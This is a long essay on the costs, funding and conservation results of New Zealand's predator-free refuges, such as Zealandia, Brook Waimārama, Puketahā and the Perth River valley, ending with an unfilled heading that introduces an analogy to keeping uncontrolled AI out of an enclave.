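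Events on Ulva in 2026 show how hard it is to know when to end a response, even after a long search. A rat died in a trap in January. Staff searched for two months, with a dog, and ended the response in early March after finding nothing more. On 13 March a camera recorded another rat, and staff later trapped two. The department counted this as a second incursion, but the search may have missed a rat. If one or two rats reach Ulva in an average year, the chance of a new one arriving in any ten days is only about 4%. Arrivals tend to come in bunches, though, which would raise that chance, and only a DNA comparison could help decide between the two explanations.

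Managers sometimes have to switch methods to clear a refuge of predators. On Adele Island in 2015, staff trapped intensively wherever they found mice, but the population grew, and in 2017 the department had to bait the island again. Once animals are breeding in several places, more local trapping may only delay an eradication that will then have to cover a larger area.

Giving up on eradicating a pest species is harder. Tawharanui's coordinator writes that a stopping rule must allow for the possibility that a site will never be pest-free again, however much its managers spend. Volunteers and donors may see a decision to stop as the end of the project. Maungatautari's managers could accept mice because most forest birds can live with them.

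Kākāpō cannot live with stoats in the same way. John Lucas, who managed the department's operations in the area, told the NZ Herald that if the Te Kākahu stoat had started hunting kākāpō, staff would probably have caught the birds and moved them. Kākāpō had only two other island populations, so the move would have protected these birds but left the species more vulnerable to later stoat incursions.

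## Costing a refuge over its lifetime

The Te Kākahu bill was for one incursion on an island with no fence. Managers of a fenced refuge also pay for the fence, the first eradication, inspection and repair, surveillance, and eventually a new fence. The price of the fence is the easiest figure to find, but it is a small part of the total over a few decades.

### The budget for Puketahā

Puketahā is a proposed refuge in the hills east of Wellington. Greater Wellington's *Puketahā Wainuiomata Ecosanctuary Feasibility Study* (2022) costs a 28.8 km fence around 3,313 ha of forest that the regional council owns and uses to collect drinking water. James Lynch, who managed the study, founded Zealandia and had proposed the Puketahā project himself, so he had a reason to present it as affordable. These are the main estimates, in 2021 dollars:

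| Item | Cost | Per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | NZ$12.1 million | NZ$3,660 |
| 16 km of new road, and a pest-proof weir | NZ$3.6 million | NZ$1,080 |
| Eradication | NZ$10.5 million | NZ$3,170 |
| Offices and field base | NZ$1.0 million | NZ$300 |
| Fence, surveillance and response teams | NZ$2.0 million a year | NZ$600 a year |
| Management and board | NZ$0.6 million a year | NZ$190 a year |
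| Reintroducing native species | NZ$0.4 million a year | NZ$125 a year |

Running costs come to about NZ$3.0 million a year, or NZ$2.5 million after expected donations and other income. Two thirds of the spending would go on the people and equipment that maintain the fence, search for intruders and remove them.

The eradication would cost almost as much as the fence. Per hectare, it would cost about ten times as much as clearing an offshore island typically did in the late 2010s, and nearly twice the estimate for Auckland Island. The plan covers fifteen species and would require up to 40 people on site to cut tracks, hunt and search for survivors.

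The study's total of NZ$41.8 million covers ten years and includes a 15% contingency. The refuge would be fully running for only the last three of those years, and the total excludes the later cost of replacing the fence. Running the refuge for another 20 years would add about NZ$50 million, and a new fence another NZ$12 million. The 30-year total would be around NZ$104 million before inflation, and the original fence would account for about 12% of it.

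The council's current project in the same hills is much cheaper because it has a more limited aim. RNZ's *$5.9 million fence to protect Wellington forest from pests* (2026) reports that the council is fencing 7,400 ha over ten years, at about NZ$800 per hectare. According to Greater Wellington's *WOWCAZUP fact sheet* (2026), the fence is meant to keep out deer, pigs and goats, and an older fence already protects two sides of the area. Jack Mace, the council's delivery director, told RNZ that the new fence would not keep out stoats or cats. A predator-proof fence around part of the area would need money from central government.

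### What a fence costs per metre

*Targeted Mop up and Robust Response Tools Can Achieve and Maintain Possum Freedom* (Cook and Mulgan, 2022) puts the price of a predator-proof fence at NZ$327 to NZ$506 per metre in 2021 dollars. It also gives a figure for Maungatautari, while *End of Extinction* (Lynch, 2025), a proposal for ten large fenced sanctuaries, gives the price of Zealandia's fence. The 14.4 km fence at Brook Waimārama cost NZ$4.2 million.

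| Fence | Prices of | Per metre | Per hectare enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealandia | 1999 | NZ$245 | NZ$9,300 |
| Brook Waimārama | 2016 | NZ$290 | NZ$6,100 |
| Maungatautari | 2021 | NZ$402 | NZ$5,615 |
| Puketahā (estimate) | 2021 | NZ$420 | NZ$3,660 |

Inflation explains at least part of the rise in the price per metre. The price per hectare is lower for the later sites because they have less fence for each hectare they enclose. Puketahā's NZ$420 excludes the road and weir, which would bring it to about NZ$540. A planner fencing steep land should ask whether a quoted price includes access for builders and repair crews.

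### Yearly cost per hectare

To compare sites, a planner can spread the price of the fence over its life and add upkeep. Let *L* be the length of the fence in metres, *A* the area in hectares, *P* the price per metre, *Y* the fence's life in years, and *m* the yearly upkeep as a share of the price. The yearly cost per hectare is:

(*L*/*A*) × *P* × (1/*Y* + *m*)

Clapperton and Day (2001), in *Cost-effectiveness of exclusion fencing for stoat and other pest control*, expected a fence to last 15 to 25 years, with annual upkeep of 1% to 4% of its price. Cook and Mulgan use about 4%. Zealandia's fence has now stood for more than 25 years, and Lynch reports that staff have replaced only small sections.

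If a fence costs NZ$400 per metre, lasts 25 years and needs 4% of its price in upkeep each year, the annual cost is NZ$32 per metre. Half of that is upkeep and half is saving for the next fence.

| Site | Fence per hectare | Fence cost per hectare per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zealandia | 38 m | NZ$1,220 |
| Brook Waimārama | 21 m | NZ$670 |
| Maungatautari | 14 m | NZ$440 |
| Puketahā | 9 m | NZ$280 |

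The larger sites cost less per hectare because their fences are shorter relative to the area they enclose. Using a fence material that lasts 15 years instead of 25 raises every figure in the last column by a third.

### The risk of one long boundary

A single large site is cheap to fence, but an animal that gets through can reach all of it. Managers can limit that risk with a second fence across the middle. For a circular site of 3,400 ha, this fence would be about 6.6 km long and cost about NZ$210,000 a year at the same rates.

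If rats reinvaded and the managers had to repeat the eradication, clearing the whole site would cost NZ$10.8 million at Puketahā's estimated NZ$3,170 per hectare. Keeping the rats in one half with the dividing fence would save NZ$5.4 million, so the fence would pay for itself if a reinvasion on that scale happened more often than about once every 26 years.

Rats have rarely re-established throughout a ring-fenced sanctuary, so the financial case for dividing one is weak. But this calculation excludes the loss of wildlife, and a refuge holding a large part of a species' remaining population has more reason to divide its land or keep some of the animals at another site.

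A long fence also wears out at about the same time along much of its length. Maungatautari's fence will be 25 years old in 2031, and replacing all 47 km at the 2021 price would cost about NZ$19 million. Replacing just under 2 km a year would spread the cost to about NZ$760,000 a year, but managers would have to start well before the oldest sections failed.

### What Brook Waimārama spends

A sanctuary's accounts include costs that a model of the fence leaves out. The Brook Waimārama Sanctuary Trust's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) gives total expenses of NZ$1.69 million before depreciation, the yearly allowance for assets wearing out. This total includes the cost of a campground the trust runs for Nelson City Council. Without the items labelled as campground costs, the sanctuary cost about NZ$1.2 million, or roughly NZ$1,700 per hectare. Total expenses were also close to NZ$1.2 million the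 previous year, when the trust ran the campground for only a month.

Brook costs about twice as much per hectare to run as Puketahā is budgeted to cost. Some of the difference comes from economies of scale, since a site needs a chief executive and an office whatever its size. Some may come from optimism in Puketahā's figure, which is a forecast, while Brook's is an audited result.

The accounts list only NZ$38,224 for biosecurity and NZ$13,007 for fencing. Those figures greatly understate the cost of defending the sanctuary, because salaried staff and volunteers do most of the work. In 2024/25 volunteers recorded 25,151 hours, including:

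- 6,769 hours on pest detection and detection cards
- 3,997 hours on track maintenance
- 1,207 hours inspecting and maintaining the fence

The volunteers' hours are equivalent to about 14 full-time jobs of 1,800 hours a year each. The trust employed the equivalent of 9.8 full-time staff, including those at the campground. Paying the volunteers NZ$30 an hour would raise its costs by about NZ$750,000 a year.

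That year the trust recorded 11 fence breaches. Three surveys of the whole sanctuary found three rats, which staff and volunteers removed, and detected mice every time.

The trust lost only NZ$1,190 before depreciation, but depreciation of NZ$416,374 brought the loss to about NZ$418,000. The trust aims to break even before depreciation, so its yearly income pays for running the sanctuary but not for replacing the fence. In 2024 it raised the fence's book value by NZ$7.6 million, far more than the fence had originally cost. If the new value reflects replacement cost, the next fence will cost the trust much more than the first.

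### Whether fencing is cheaper than control

Clapperton and Day compared the cost of 25 years of fencing with that of 25 years of trapping and poisoning without a fence. They assumed that the first eradication would cost the same either way and left it out.

| Site | Fence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ha, ring fence | NZ$0.5–3.1 million | NZ$0.5–1.6 million |
| 1,000 ha, ring fence | NZ$0.8–4.3 million | NZ$0.9–3.1 million |
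| 750 ha, peninsula fence | NZ$0.2–0.5 million | NZ$0.7–2.3 million |

They concluded that fences were definitely cost-effective on peninsulas and at sites of 5,000 ha or more, and probably could be at sites of 100 to 1,000 ha. In their model, a peninsula fence paid for itself in as little as four years.

The comparison's weak point is its fence price of NZ$50 to NZ$85 per metre, which came from an unpublished estimate that Day had written with MacGibbon for Xcluder, the company selling the fence. Zealandia's fence had cost NZ$245 per metre two years earlier. At that price, and with the comparison's most favourable assumptions about everything else, the fence around 1,000 ha would cost about NZ$3.5 million over 25 years, more than the highest estimate for control. The peninsula fence would cost about NZ$0.8 million, which is still less than most of the range estimated for control. But Tawharanui's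 record shows that managers of a peninsula would also have to keep trapping behind the fence.

Doelle's *Evaluation of predator-proof fenced biodiversity projects* overstates the cost of fencing relative to predator control at unfenced sites. It cites a 2011 survey by Scofield, Cullen and Wang, who put the cost of fencing at about NZ$3,365 per hectare over 25 years. Doelle calls this one to two orders of magnitude more than the NZ$11 to NZ$96 per hectare for unfenced sites, but that range covers only a single year. Spread over 25 years, fencing costs about NZ$135 per hectare a year, which is 1.4 to 12 times as much as control at unfenced sites.

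Even NZ$135 is too low for a full comparison. It matches the fences' capital cost of NZ$24 million divided by the 7,133 ha they enclosed and spread over 25 years, without upkeep. Adding 4% of the capital cost a year for upkeep would double it. Only 12 of the 18 project managers replied to the survey, and few supplied figures for depreciation.

Norbury, Hutcheon and colleagues (2014), in *Pest fencing or pest trapping*, compared three methods over 50 years, discounting future costs. They used data from two large Department of Conservation programmes and adjusted each method's cost for how well it reduced predator numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

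| Method | Effectiveness | Most cost-effective for |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion fence | 1.0 | Less than about 1 ha |
| "Leaky" fence, cheaper but not fully predator-proof | 0.9 | 1–219 ha |
| Trapping | 0.6 | More than 219 ha |

The site size at which trapping becomes a better choice than a leaky fence depends heavily on the cost of trapping. If maintaining a trap cost NZ$100 a year instead of NZ$300, or if the belt of traps around the site were 500 m wide instead of 1,500 m, trapping would be the best choice for sites larger than only 11 to 15 ha.

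Norbury and colleagues found that trapping compared better with fencing as sites got larger, while Clapperton and Day found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from how they priced predator control. Clapperton and Day used the same range of control costs per hectare for every site size, so only the fence became cheaper per hectare as the site grew. Norbury and colleagues included a belt of traps around the site to catch incoming predators, which makes trapping very expensive per hectare at small sites.

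If the belt has the same density of traps as the site, their assumptions of 0.2 traps per hectare and NZ$300 per trap give a trapping cost of about NZ$470 per hectare a year for a circular site of 219 ha. For a circular site of 3,400 ha, the cost is about NZ$130 per hectare, because the belt is much smaller relative to the site.

The scale of effectiveness also limits how planners can use the result. On that scale, trapping has 60% of the value of a full fence, which is reasonable for species that benefit steadily as predators become scarcer. The two native skinks that Norbury and colleagues checked recovered largely as the model predicted. But a saddleback population that needs a site without rats gets no lasting benefit from a 60% reduction, and Norbury and colleagues say their results do not apply to such species. To protect them on the mainland, planners should compare fences with other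 ways of reaching zero predators, even if trapping costs less.

### Rivers and mountains instead of a fence

In South Westland, Zero Invasive Predators used natural barriers to keep possums out of an unfenced valley. The Perth River valley site covers 11,642 ha, about 8,700 ha of it suitable for possums. Cold, fast rivers form about 19 km of the boundary, and permanent snow and ice protect most of the rest. Mulgan and Cook describe the result, and Mulgan works for the company.

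Helicopters spread 1080 twice in 2019, each time after two rounds of harmless bait, and possum detections fell by more than 99%. The company then used a network of 142 trail cameras, about one for every 35 ha. A dispenser beside each camera released a little fresh mayonnaise every night to attract animals. When a camera filmed a possum, staff went in with a dog and set traps that sent a satellite signal when they closed.

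The last few possums took a long time to remove. Two survivors in the upper valley appeared on camera on only 19 nights in 11 months before staff caught them in June 2020. Other survivors lower down apparently died in March, when the company dropped more poison against a growing group of ship rats.

After that, staff caught eight possums in two years, so about four a year were getting in. Because the count is so small, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from two to eight a year. All eight turned up near the head of one river, where the water sometimes runs very low and there is a pass at 1,520 m. Cook and Mulgan had expected mostly young males, but only one of the eight was a young male, and two were adult females. Staff caught the possums before they could establish a population.

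The elimination cost NZ$163.75 per hectare, and defending the site afterwards cost NZ$15.70 per hectare a year. Both figures are based on the 8,659 ha treated with poison in the first operation, and would be about a quarter lower if spread over the whole site. The yearly figure is extrapolated from less than six months of spending.

More importantly, the yearly defence cost of NZ$15.70 covers only catching possums that survived the aerial poisoning or arrived later. The poisoning also targeted rats and stoats, but the figure doesn't include catching their survivors and newcomers. Rats breed faster than possums, and stoats swim well, so a river that stops possums may not stop them.

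| Approach | Initial cost per hectare | Yearly cost per hectare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore island | About NZ$300 | NZ$17–160 for surveillance | Free of target pests |
| Fenced site (Puketahā estimate) | NZ$8,200 | NZ$760 | Free of pests except mice |
| Perth River valley | NZ$164 | NZ$16 | Possums removed |
| Trapping and poisoning on the ground | – | NZ$25–60 | Low numbers |
| Repeated aerial 1080 | – | About NZ$10 | Low numbers for a time after each drop |

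The figures date from about 2017 to 2021. The island surveillance costs exclude responding to incursions, and the Puketahā figure is net of donations and other income.

Over 25 years, the Perth valley method would cost about NZ$560 per hectare and repeated aerial poisoning about NZ$250. For roughly twice the cost, managers would have almost no possums instead of a population that recovers between drops. The cost could fall if the company clears the neighbouring valleys, since fewer possums would then reach the boundary. But the method needs a site with suitable rivers and mountains, and most of New Zealand's warm lowland forest has neither.

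### When the money stops

A refuge loses its value quickly if nobody can pay to defend it. Suppose Puketahā were running and its managers closed it for a year to save NZ$2.5 million in net running costs. If predators re-established, another eradication would cost NZ$10.5 million. The saving would be worthwhile only if the chance of reinvasion were below about 24%, even without counting the wildlife lost. Mammals came through Maungatautari's fence 17 times in one year when staff were repairing it promptly, so leaving Puketahā without staff for a year would be far too risky.

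An interruption in predator control is easier to recover from than a lapse in defending a refuge. If managers skip a year of trapping in an unfenced forest, predators increase and fewer chicks survive, but they can resume trapping with the same methods. Where funding is unreliable, planners may do better to control predators over a large area than to build a refuge they may be unable to defend.

According to Greater Wellington's study, none of New Zealand's fenced sanctuaries has had to close and all have reasonably healthy balance sheets, though they are vulnerable in a crisis. Most have not yet had to replace a fence. A balance sheet can also be misleading, because a sanctuary can't sell its fence to pay its staff. In June 2025, Brook had net assets of NZ$17.8 million but only NZ$292,000 in cash, and it had not yet spent NZ$259,000 of the grants it had received for specific purposes. Its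 treasurer described liquidity as "extremely tight".

Local councils provide much of the financial security. Wellington City Council appoints the trustees of Zealandia, which began as a community trust, and Maungatautari also relies on council funding. At Brook, grants from government bodies made up 12% of revenue in 2024/25. Judging by the campground figures, Nelson City Council also paid a management fee of about NZ$400,000, which the accounts include in commercial revenue. With that fee included, public bodies provided about 36% of revenue.

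Visitors can cover most of a refuge's costs if it is in the right place. Lynch reports that Zealandia has more than 130,000 visitors a year and earns about 80% of its revenue from memberships and commercial activities. Brook had 14,387 paying visitors, and admissions brought in NZ$133,197, or 8% of its revenue. A sanctuary outside a large city may not be able to repeat Zealandia's results.

Visitor income can also fall when costs rise. In May 2025 heavy rain opened a hole under Brook's fence and jammed a culvert open, which set off an incursion response. Bad weather that year also forced the sanctuary to close to visitors at times and cancel an open day. The trust's emergency appeal raised more than NZ$115,000 within ten days, but a refuge should already have money in reserve for urgent repairs.

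It is often easier to fund a fence with one-off grants than to fund the wages of the people who look after it. A national lottery grant of NZ$1.75 million and more than NZ$1 million from Nelson City Council helped pay for Brook's fence. A few years later, the trust's yearly budget fell from NZ$850,000 to NZ$660,000, and in January 2020 the trust announced a compulsory entry fee.

Grants have become hard to win. In 2025 the Department of Conservation's Community Fund received 291 applications for more than NZ$141 million and gave NZ$9.2 million to 20 groups. One of them, Brook, received NZ$351,232 over three years. That is about NZ$117,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the sanctuary's running costs, and the trust will have to replace it when the grant ends.

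National funding for unfenced projects changed in the same period. In May 2025 the government announced that it would close Predator Free 2050 Ltd, a state-owned company that had funded large predator-removal projects, and move its work to the Department of Conservation. Some projects still received new money. Predator Free Wellington (2026) welcomed government funding in March 2026 but said it would still need support from councils, businesses, donors and residents.

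Brook's trustees want a more permanent source of income, so they have set up a foundation that they hope to build up to NZ$10 million. In June 2025 it held NZ$410,000 and expected another NZ$500,000 from bequests. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, NZ$10 million would provide NZ$400,000 a year, nearly enough to cover the sanctuary's depreciation but only a third of its running costs.

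## Judging whether a refuge does its job

A well-funded, predator-free refuge can still do little for the native species inside. To judge a refuge, a planner needs to know whether those species are better off than they would have been without it, and whether the same money would have helped them more elsewhere. Ecologists argued over both questions in 2011 and 2012, before there was much evidence on either.

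### The dispute over fenced sanctuaries

*Are predator-proof fences the answer to New Zealand's terrestrial faunal biodiversity crisis?* (Scofield, Cullen and Wang, 2011) called many fenced sanctuaries little more than "expensive zoos", surrounded by degraded land that could never support the animals inside. The 12 sanctuaries that answered its questionnaire rated restoring ecosystems as both their main goal and their greatest achievement. Scofield and colleagues used a stricter test, a change in a species' official threat status, and found that no release into a fenced sanctuary had yet achieved one. This test makes sense if the aim is to prevent extinctions, because a species that is already secure elsewhere gains little from one more population.

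Innes and colleagues replied that it was too early for such a test. Assessors judge threat status from population changes over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and nearly all the larger fences were at most about seven years old. Innes and colleagues added that 19 kinds of bird had improved in status between 2005 and 2008, and that four of these had been released in fenced sanctuaries. This is weak evidence for fences, because the fenced populations were new and the birds also had populations on islands.

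Scofield and colleagues also argued that no population behind a fence can be self-sustaining, since someone has to maintain the fence forever. Innes and colleagues objected that this definition came from work on British birds. In New Zealand it would also rule out many island populations, because people have to keep rats off the islands. Innes and colleagues were right about the definition, but a population that depends on people is still at risk if their funding ends.

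The two sides also disagreed about what sanctuaries are for, which bird counts cannot settle. Scofield and colleagues wanted to prioritise species at immediate risk of extinction, and argued that islands and unfenced predator control could protect them more cheaply. Innes and colleagues agreed that islands were cheaper to maintain, but also valued restored forest and public involvement. They cited 45 interviews at four sanctuaries, in which people mentioned indirect benefits, such as education and community involvement, twice as often as direct benefits to wildlife.

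In *Fenced sanctuaries need critical evaluation* (2012), Scofield and Cullen accepted that sanctuaries had many goals and met some of them. But they said the reply by Innes and colleagues had not disputed that nobody had properly assessed the costs of fences or whether fences helped conserve species, or that cheaper methods could do more for threatened species nationally. They were largely right about costs, but Innes and colleagues had offered some early, partly unpublished evidence of benefits.

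### Comparing birds inside and outside

Better evidence comes from *Fenced sanctuaries deliver conservation benefits for most common and threatened native island birds* (Bombaci, Pejchar and Innes, 2018, *Ecosphere*), which compared three fenced sanctuaries with three forests that had little or no predator control. Nine endemic bird species (those found only in New Zealand) were more common in the sanctuaries, by 0.27 to 9.00 birds per hectare. Introduced birds and natives whose ancestors reached New Zealand more recently did not differ significantly between the sanctuaries and the other forests.

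In the dissertation *Restoring island birds and seed dispersal in New Zealand’s fenced mainland island sanctuaries* (2018), Bombaci compared birds at Maungatautari, Tawharanui and Rotokare with those in a partner forest 25 to 40 km from each sanctuary. Observers visited 297 points between February and April in 2016 and 2017, and measured the distance to each bird they saw or heard. Because people miss more birds at greater distances, Bombaci used these measurements to estimate how many birds the observers had missed, and so how many there were per hectare.

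Four of the nine species, including the kākā and the saddleback, lived only in the sanctuaries. For these birds, the result shows that populations can live behind a fence, but not how much the fence increased their numbers. Nobody had comparable counts from before the fences were built, so some of the differences for the other species could have existed already. The study also compared fencing with doing almost nothing, so it could not test whether unfenced trapping and poisoning would have been better value.

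*Long-term biodiversity trajectories for pest managed ecological restorations* (Binny, Innes and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing this. It combined data from seven fenced sanctuaries and nine unfenced ones under intensive predator control. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research reports that the study used 447 measures, such as counts of birds, insects or seedlings, to estimate the benefit compared with no control.

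The benefits were greatest in the fenced sanctuaries. Birds recovered fastest in the first five years at both kinds of site. After that, the benefits levelled off at the unfenced sites but kept growing behind fences, so a short study would underestimate the advantage of a fence. These estimates don't measure the benefit per dollar, so Scofield and Cullen's third point is still open, although their second has largely been answered for birds.

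The best evidence about breeding comes from Hawaii. *Mammal-exclusion fencing improves the nesting success of an endangered native Hawaiian waterbird* describes a study that used cameras to watch nests at one fenced and one unfenced site. At least one egg hatched in all nine nests inside the fence, and in 10 of the 21 outside. Predators destroyed six of the 11 nests that failed. Because the study compared only two sites, something other than the fence could explain part of the difference.

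### How Zealandia's wildlife changed

Miskelly (2018), in *Changes in the forest bird community of an urban sanctuary*, used 5,760 five-minute counts to track birds at Zealandia over 21 years. Volunteers made a third of the counts before the fence was built, a third in 2002–05 (after the mammals had gone) and a third in 2013–16 (after several released species had become common). Endemic species rose from 21% to 83% of the birds recorded, and records of tūī increased 11-fold.

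Removing the mammals made little difference to most of the birds already living there. The species most vulnerable to predators had disappeared long before, and most of those that remained could live with rats and stoats. When the released birds became common, some of the species already there declined. Between the first and last sets of counts, records fell by 66% for silvereyes, 57% for fantails and 40% for grey warblers, all small native songbirds.

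There was no comparison site outside the fence for the whole period, so a regional decline could explain these losses. But in 2013–15 all three species were more common in Wellington's unfenced reserves than in Zealandia, which supports Miskelly's explanation that the returning birds outcompeted them. Judging Zealandia only by its fantails would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

Of the ten endemic species released between 2000 and 2011, weka and tomtits did not establish, and bellbirds declined after an initial increase.

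Results for insects have been mixed. Innes and colleagues cite research by Watts and others which found that adult tree wētā at Maungatautari increased 12-fold after the mammals were removed, and other wētā 52-fold. The researchers used pitfall traps and tracking tunnels, which record more wētā when the insects walk around more, so the populations may have grown by less than this. The researchers also collected these data before mice became abundant on the mountain, and the later experiment there found fewer wētā where there were many mice.

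Zealandia's beetles declined for six years after the eradication before their numbers stabilised. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research suggests that growing bird populations, or mice, may explain similar declines elsewhere. It also reports that few sanctuaries have good long-term data on frogs and lizards, which are especially vulnerable to mice.

To measure these effects properly, managers need counts from before the eradication and from a similar place without a refuge. If an insect's numbers triple inside the fence and double outside, the refuge accounts for at most a 50% increase over what would have happened anyway.

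### Species that have returned or recovered

By 2012, fenced sanctuaries had brought several animals back to the mainland for the first time in a century, including the little spotted kiwi, the hihi, Hamilton's frog and the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile. Over ten years, conservation managers had moved 40 species to fenced sites in 63 operations, compared with 82 operations on pest-free islands.

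Saddlebacks and hihi need a predator-free island or a fenced sanctuary. But Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research reports that robins and kōkako, a large songbird, can recover in unfenced reserves with predator trapping and poisoning, as kiwi and tūī do.

*New Zealand Welcomes a Record 90 Kakapo Chicks* (Kuta, 2026) puts the kākāpō population at 325, up from 51 in 1995. Predator-free islands made that recovery possible. *Environment* (Local Matters, 2026) reports a record 418 breeding pairs of kōkako in the Hunua Ranges, an unfenced forest near Auckland. This result supports Scofield and colleagues, who had used kōkako as an example of a bird that people could protect without fences.

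Kiwi have also returned to the unfenced hills around Wellington. Mongabay's *Iwi and community-led effort return kiwi to Wellington for first time* (2026) reports that people have moved more than 250 birds there. In September 2026, the project's founder told Mathias about removing the last of the birds' transmitters (*‘It was 10 years of work, all in one moment’*, 2026). The number of birds released shows the scale of the effort, but the project's success will depend on how many survive and breed.

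The orange-fronted parakeet is a better argument for fences, and Brook Waimārama is one of its main refuges. The Department of Conservation's *Retired bird couple become parents again* (2026) reports that staff released 12 captive-bred parakeets into a South Island valley in November 2026, but the wild populations there still can't sustain themselves. Because the species remains critically endangered, Brook has not passed Scofield and colleagues' test. Losing the sanctuary would still be a serious setback.

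At Farewell Spit, at the top of the South Island, managers are combining a fence with trapping. The new 4 km predator-resistant fence gives extra protection to about 2,000 ha, according to the Department of Conservation's *New takahē chick a boost for conservation at Onetahua/Farewell Spit* (2026). Eight takahē, large flightless rails, arrived in 2026 and produced their first chick in October. Scofield and colleagues had recommended cheaper, less secure fences for species such as takahē. One chick is too little evidence to show whether the Farewell Spit fence works.

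### How a population can fail behind a sound boundary

A population can be too small to last even if no predator ever gets in. *Now that we have our pest-proof fence, are we safe or trapped?* (Parks, Clifton and colleagues, 2012) points out that a fence can isolate the animals it protects. In a small, isolated population, relatives soon have to breed with each other, which can reduce fertility and resistance to disease. *Conserving large carnivores* (2015) reports that inbreeding has measurably reduced both in several small populations of African lions.

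A simple model shows how the risk depends on numbers. If *N* animals breed at random, the population loses an average of 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety each generation. After *t* generations, the share it keeps is:

(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

| Breeding animals | Genetic variety lost in ten generations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 18% |
| 65 | 7% |
| 500 | 1% |

Most fenced sanctuaries cover less than 240 ha. The smallest difference that Bombaci and colleagues found was 0.27 birds per hectare, and at that density 240 ha would hold about 65 birds. The loss would be faster than the table shows, because some birds never breed and others produce far more young than average.

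A population can recover from a small start if it grows quickly. If all 36 saddlebacks rescued from Big South Cape had bred, the first generation would have lost only about 1.4% of the genetic variation in those birds. The greater danger is staying small for many generations. Managers can reduce this danger by moving a few animals between refuges, although this helps less if all the refuges were stocked from the same small group.

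Birds can also leave a refuge and die outside. Suppose a population would grow by 20% a year if every bird stayed. If more than about 17% leave each year and none return, the population will shrink, even if every bird inside is safe. The risk is greater in small refuges because birds don't have to fly far to leave.

Animals in a refuge may also lose their wariness of predators. *Expansion of Vertebrate Pest Exclusion Fencing and Its Potential Benefits*, a paper about Australia, identifies this and overcrowding as problems for fenced reserves. It suggests that large fenced farming areas with very few predators could help animals become warier before they return to the wild. *Mini Safe Havens for population recovery and reintroductions ‘beyond-the-fence’* describes other temporary uses of fences, such as protecting young animals until they are less vulnerable.

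New Zealand's native animals started with few defences against mammals, so they have less wariness to lose. But a population that never meets a predator has no chance to develop wariness, which matters most if managers hope to release its descendants where some rats or stoats remain.

### Birds that spread beyond the fence

Zealandia has supplied birds to much of Wellington. Miskelly reports that between 2011 and 2016, surveyors recorded kākā at 43 of 100 counting points outside the fence, up to 10 km away. They recorded red-crowned parakeets at 21 points and saddlebacks at 19. At least five of the species released in Zealandia have bred successfully in nearby reserves, but cats and rats have caused most nesting attempts to fail.

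Native birds have become more common across Wellington. Wellington City Council (2019) reported significant increases in tūī, kākā, saddlebacks, red-crowned parakeets and kererū, the native pigeon, and linked them to Zealandia. RNZ's *Wellington's native bird numbers continue to soar* (2024) reports that encounters with native birds had risen by 55% since 2011, and credits predator trapping by the council and residents. RNZ's *Future of capital's native birds rosier thanks to Zealandia sanctuary, predator control* (2023) credits both Zealandia and predator control.

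These explanations are compatible, and their importance varies by species. Tūī already lived in Wellington and increased when people controlled rats and possums in its parks, so they might have recovered without Zealandia. By 2013–15 they were about as common in the city's other reserves as inside the fence. Saddlebacks had been missing from the mainland for about a century, so any in Wellington could only have come from the sanctuary.

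Plants may benefit from spillover too. Lawrence's *Fenced Nature Preserves Have Benefits Beyond Their Boundaries* describes a study at Orokonui, near Dunedin, in which researchers led by Andrew Tanentzap counted fruit trees in 2005, before the fence was built, and again eight years later. The trees had increased inside the sanctuary and up to 500 m outside it. The researchers also saw fruit-eating birds from the sanctuary's bird community up to 20 km away, though fewer than inside, and think birds are carrying the seeds.

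A 500 m wide strip around the outside of Orokonui's 8.7 km fence would cover about 500 ha, compared with 307 ha inside. The benefits could therefore reach more land outside the sanctuary than inside, although they are probably weaker outside.

The surroundings also have to suit the birds. Predator Free NZ's *What's outside the fence matters too* describes research by Olivia Burge and colleagues on the habitat around sanctuaries, which can provide extra food and room for growing populations. In Wellington, Dunedin and Hamilton, "halo" projects control predators near the fences so that more of the birds that leave survive. Without this control, cats and rats may kill the birds that leave. If the projects remove enough predators, fewer will also be nearby to enter when a tree falls on the fence.

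### A permanent system or a way to buy time

If New Zealand achieves its Predator Free 2050 goal, most species will no longer need refuges from rats, possums and stoats. The whole country will then be one large refuge, with quarantine at its ports and airports. Existing refuges could supply animals to restock the rest of the country. Some fences would still be useful for keeping out mice, which the goal does not include.

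An unfenced community project on the Russell Peninsula, in the far north, had about 1,000 ha free of rats and 2,000 ha free of possums by November 2026, according to the Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026). Rats still occasionally swim there or arrive by boat. The project aims to have 2,000 ha free of rats by September 2027 and 3,000 ha free of possums by 2031.

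The project uses 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations, and about 98% of the peninsula's roughly 1,000 landowners support it. The other 20 or so may not allow access, and rats could breed on a single property where nobody can set traps. Workers have begun removing traps from areas with nothing left to catch. This saves labour, but they will need to keep enough devices there to detect new arrivals.

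Russell's kiwi have increased too, although the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. The estimate rose from "a few hundred" in 2016 to about 2,200 in 2025, and reported growth was close to 10% a year. At that rate, there would have to have been about 930 birds in 2016. Growth may have been faster at first, or the early estimate may have been much too low.

Carolyn King, who studied stoats for more than 50 years, doubts that such local successes will soon make the whole country predator-free. In the University of Waikato's *Stoat expert’s warning for New Zealand’s pest-free future* (2025), she calls the 2050 goal "out of reach at the moment". She supports local trapping because it helps birds breed, but warns that predators return as soon as it stops. For the most endangered species, she would rather build more fenced sanctuaries than spend the same money extending trapping across the country.

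Her argument is strongest for birds such as saddlebacks and hihi, because trapping over a wider area would not help them if a few rats survived. It is weaker for kiwi and kōkako, which have recovered without fences, because the money for a fence can instead pay for trapping over a much larger area.

King also recommends fences for remote high country, where people can't trap intensively enough. But a fence also needs people nearby who can respond quickly to a breach. Maungatautari's crew aims to reach one within 90 minutes, while a crew that had to wait for a helicopter and good weather could take days. New fenced sanctuaries would probably be most useful where workers can reach the whole fence quickly and at least one species inside cannot survive alongside even a few predators.

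## What an enclave free of uncontrolled AI would have to keep out

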